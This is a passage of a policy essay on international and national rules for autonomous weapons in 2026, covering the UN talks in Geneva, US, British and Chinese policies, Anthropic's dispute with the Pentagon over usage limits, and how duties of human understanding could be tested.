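The ICRC wanted to go further than the July draft. It proposed a ban on weapons that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It doubted that armies could use these in realistic combat without serious risk to civilians, the wounded and people trying to surrender. It also expected them to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when it detects a person can hardly meet that standard. The risk of spread is the stronger argument against those who think a disciplined army could use such weapons well, because it does not depend on how that army behaves.

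Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies, which is widely accepted, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, which is similar to Arkin's argument. The delegate also said that each state should decide what form human control takes, which would leave other states little basis for objecting to how Russia controls its weapons.

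The United States praised the September text and asked for more time. Its delegate proposed a mandate of several years, expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they apply the law. The delegate named the review of modified weapons as one subject the group had not had time to settle. These exchanges could be useful because armies reveal so little about their practice, but a state with something to hide could decline to take part.

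Russia and the United States did not always agree. The day before adoption, Russia asked the group to restore a phrase saying that the law of war applies regardless of the technology used. The United States objected that some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, depend on the technology.

### Two more years

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. According to Anews, states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

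The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that states settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Greek news site Infocom reports that about 100 countries supported the call for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

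Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Both are right. The mandate is the first whose goal is an instrument rather than a list of elements, but the states that blocked a binding instrument in November will still have to agree to one in two years.

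The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a protocol. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would probably be stricter, but the main producers of autonomous weapons could stay out of it, as several major military powers have stayed out of those two. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks for this reason. A strict treaty might still stigmatise the weapons even if those producers didn't join, and a weak protocol that they did join could legitimise them.

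### American policy before and after the rewrite

The United States has had written rules for its autonomous weapons since 2012. The current directive, from January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum.

Its procedures are more definite. Developers must test the hardware and software and show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, they must test it again. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces receive them. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

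These rules cover much of what was dropped in Geneva, including testing after changes and technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. The United States therefore seems to have objected less to the ideas than to accepting them as international commitments. The present administration may no longer want them as domestic policy either. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The 2023 version was still the latest when the article appeared that summer.

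The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine suggests one way the directive could be rewritten. It describes AI that starts actions while humans monitor it, which would put people on the loop rather than in it. Those actions might be something short of an attack, such as moving a drone to get a better view. The Pentagon says commanders now make every decision, which is compatible with the doctrine because the doctrine describes what may come. But that assurance does not limit what the Pentagon may do under a new directive.

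Congress could set limits by law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite on its own. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a section on autonomous weapons, based largely on a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted it as part of the bill's basic text. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds what a weapon must provide:

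- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The third and fourth requirements come closest to addressing understandability, because operators can use monitoring data during an attack and investigators can use the records afterward. In that respect, the Senate draft would do more for traceability than the text that states adopted in Geneva.

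The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses would be especially valuable because accident reports leave them out. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to confirm that weapons perform as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office might then be unable to pay for the thousands of trials needed to prove a low failure rate.

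Although the bill sets limits on the technology, it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. Another section would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI is eroding its troops' essential skills. The committee also wants a new robotics and autonomous systems command to take charge of joint training, doctrine and the preparation of forces.

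The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave the details to the Pentagon. Neither version was law in the summer, and Liang considered the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain. If the House approach prevails, the Pentagon will continue to decide how much its own operators must understand about the weapons they use.

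### May a supplier set limits?

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of the Maven targeting system, refused contract changes that would have removed bans on using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

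The Pentagon's position has a serious argument behind it. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. If every supplier could add conditions, officers might discover during a war that a tool would not do something the law allows. A supplier can also misjudge a military situation it knows little about.

However, the word "lawful" limits use less here than it would in most contracts, because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and the main American rules are a policy that the Pentagon can change. A use may therefore be lawful even though nobody has shown that the model is reliable enough for it. The developer knows a good deal about how its model fails and, like any manufacturer, has good reason not to sell its product for a purpose it knows the product is unfit for.

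The safeguard was also narrower than the publicity might suggest. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows a model to propose targets for officers to approve, which is how the Pentagon describes its use of Maven. If an officer approves a target within seconds and has no other evidence, the model in effect chooses who is attacked, even though the company has kept its rule. One company's refusal also cannot stop an army from buying another company's model. Company limits can delay a use and draw attention to it, but they are a poor substitute for public rules.

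### Britain and China

The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so Britain does not insist on a person in the loop. The policy is stricter about understanding. The relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to do so. The design requirement is useful because an army that relies on training alone can end up with a machine nobody can understand.

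China took a different approach in a paper it submitted to the expert group the same year. It proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. Such weapons are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, almost none will qualify, and adding an off switch would exempt a weapon from the ban. The fifth feature addresses a real problem, since people cannot understand a weapon that has learned to behave in ways they don't expect, but it leaves out most weapons that are hard to understand, because those do not learn during use.

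Britain and China both welcomed the September text. Britain asked for a new mandate that builds on it and keeps broad support, and China asked for one that all sides could accept. Neither called for a binding treaty in its statement at the preparatory meeting.

### Who has to understand what

| Text | Who has to understand | What, and when | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN experts' elements, 2026 | Not specified in the chair's summary | The weapon's use and expected effects, in different circumstances | Little, without an agreed standard |
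| ICRC's proposals | The people who activate the weapon | Its possible effects, before activation | Reliability, and limits on targets, area and time |
| American directive, 2023 | Trained operators, and relevant technical staff | Operators: the weapon's status and their own tasks, during use. Staff: its technology and data | Performance in realistic trials, and whether operators understand the display |
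| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | Commanders, operators and later reviewers | Monitoring data during use, and the reasons for selecting a target afterwards | Whether people can stop it in time, and whether the records are complete |
| British policy, 2022 | The relevant people | The system and its outputs | Whether the design includes means of understanding it |
| Chinese paper, 2022 | Not specified | Whether the weapon's learning stays within human expectations | Whether people can stop it |

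Duties that describe a physical result are the easiest to test. Testers can order a weapon to stop and measure how far it travels after the order, or launch it with a 20-minute limit and check whether it is still searching after 21. They can test records by giving an investigator the saved data from a staged attack and asking which object the weapon selected and why. If the investigator's answer does not match what happened, the records are inadequate.

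"Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "context-appropriate" control cannot be tested in this way until someone specifies what they require of a particular weapon. States would probably not have agreed on anything stricter, but a government can define the standard for each weapon when approving it, for example by setting a pass mark for a timed test of operators like the one suggested for the checkpoint robot. Neither the American directive nor the Senate draft, as Liang describes it, sets such a pass mark.
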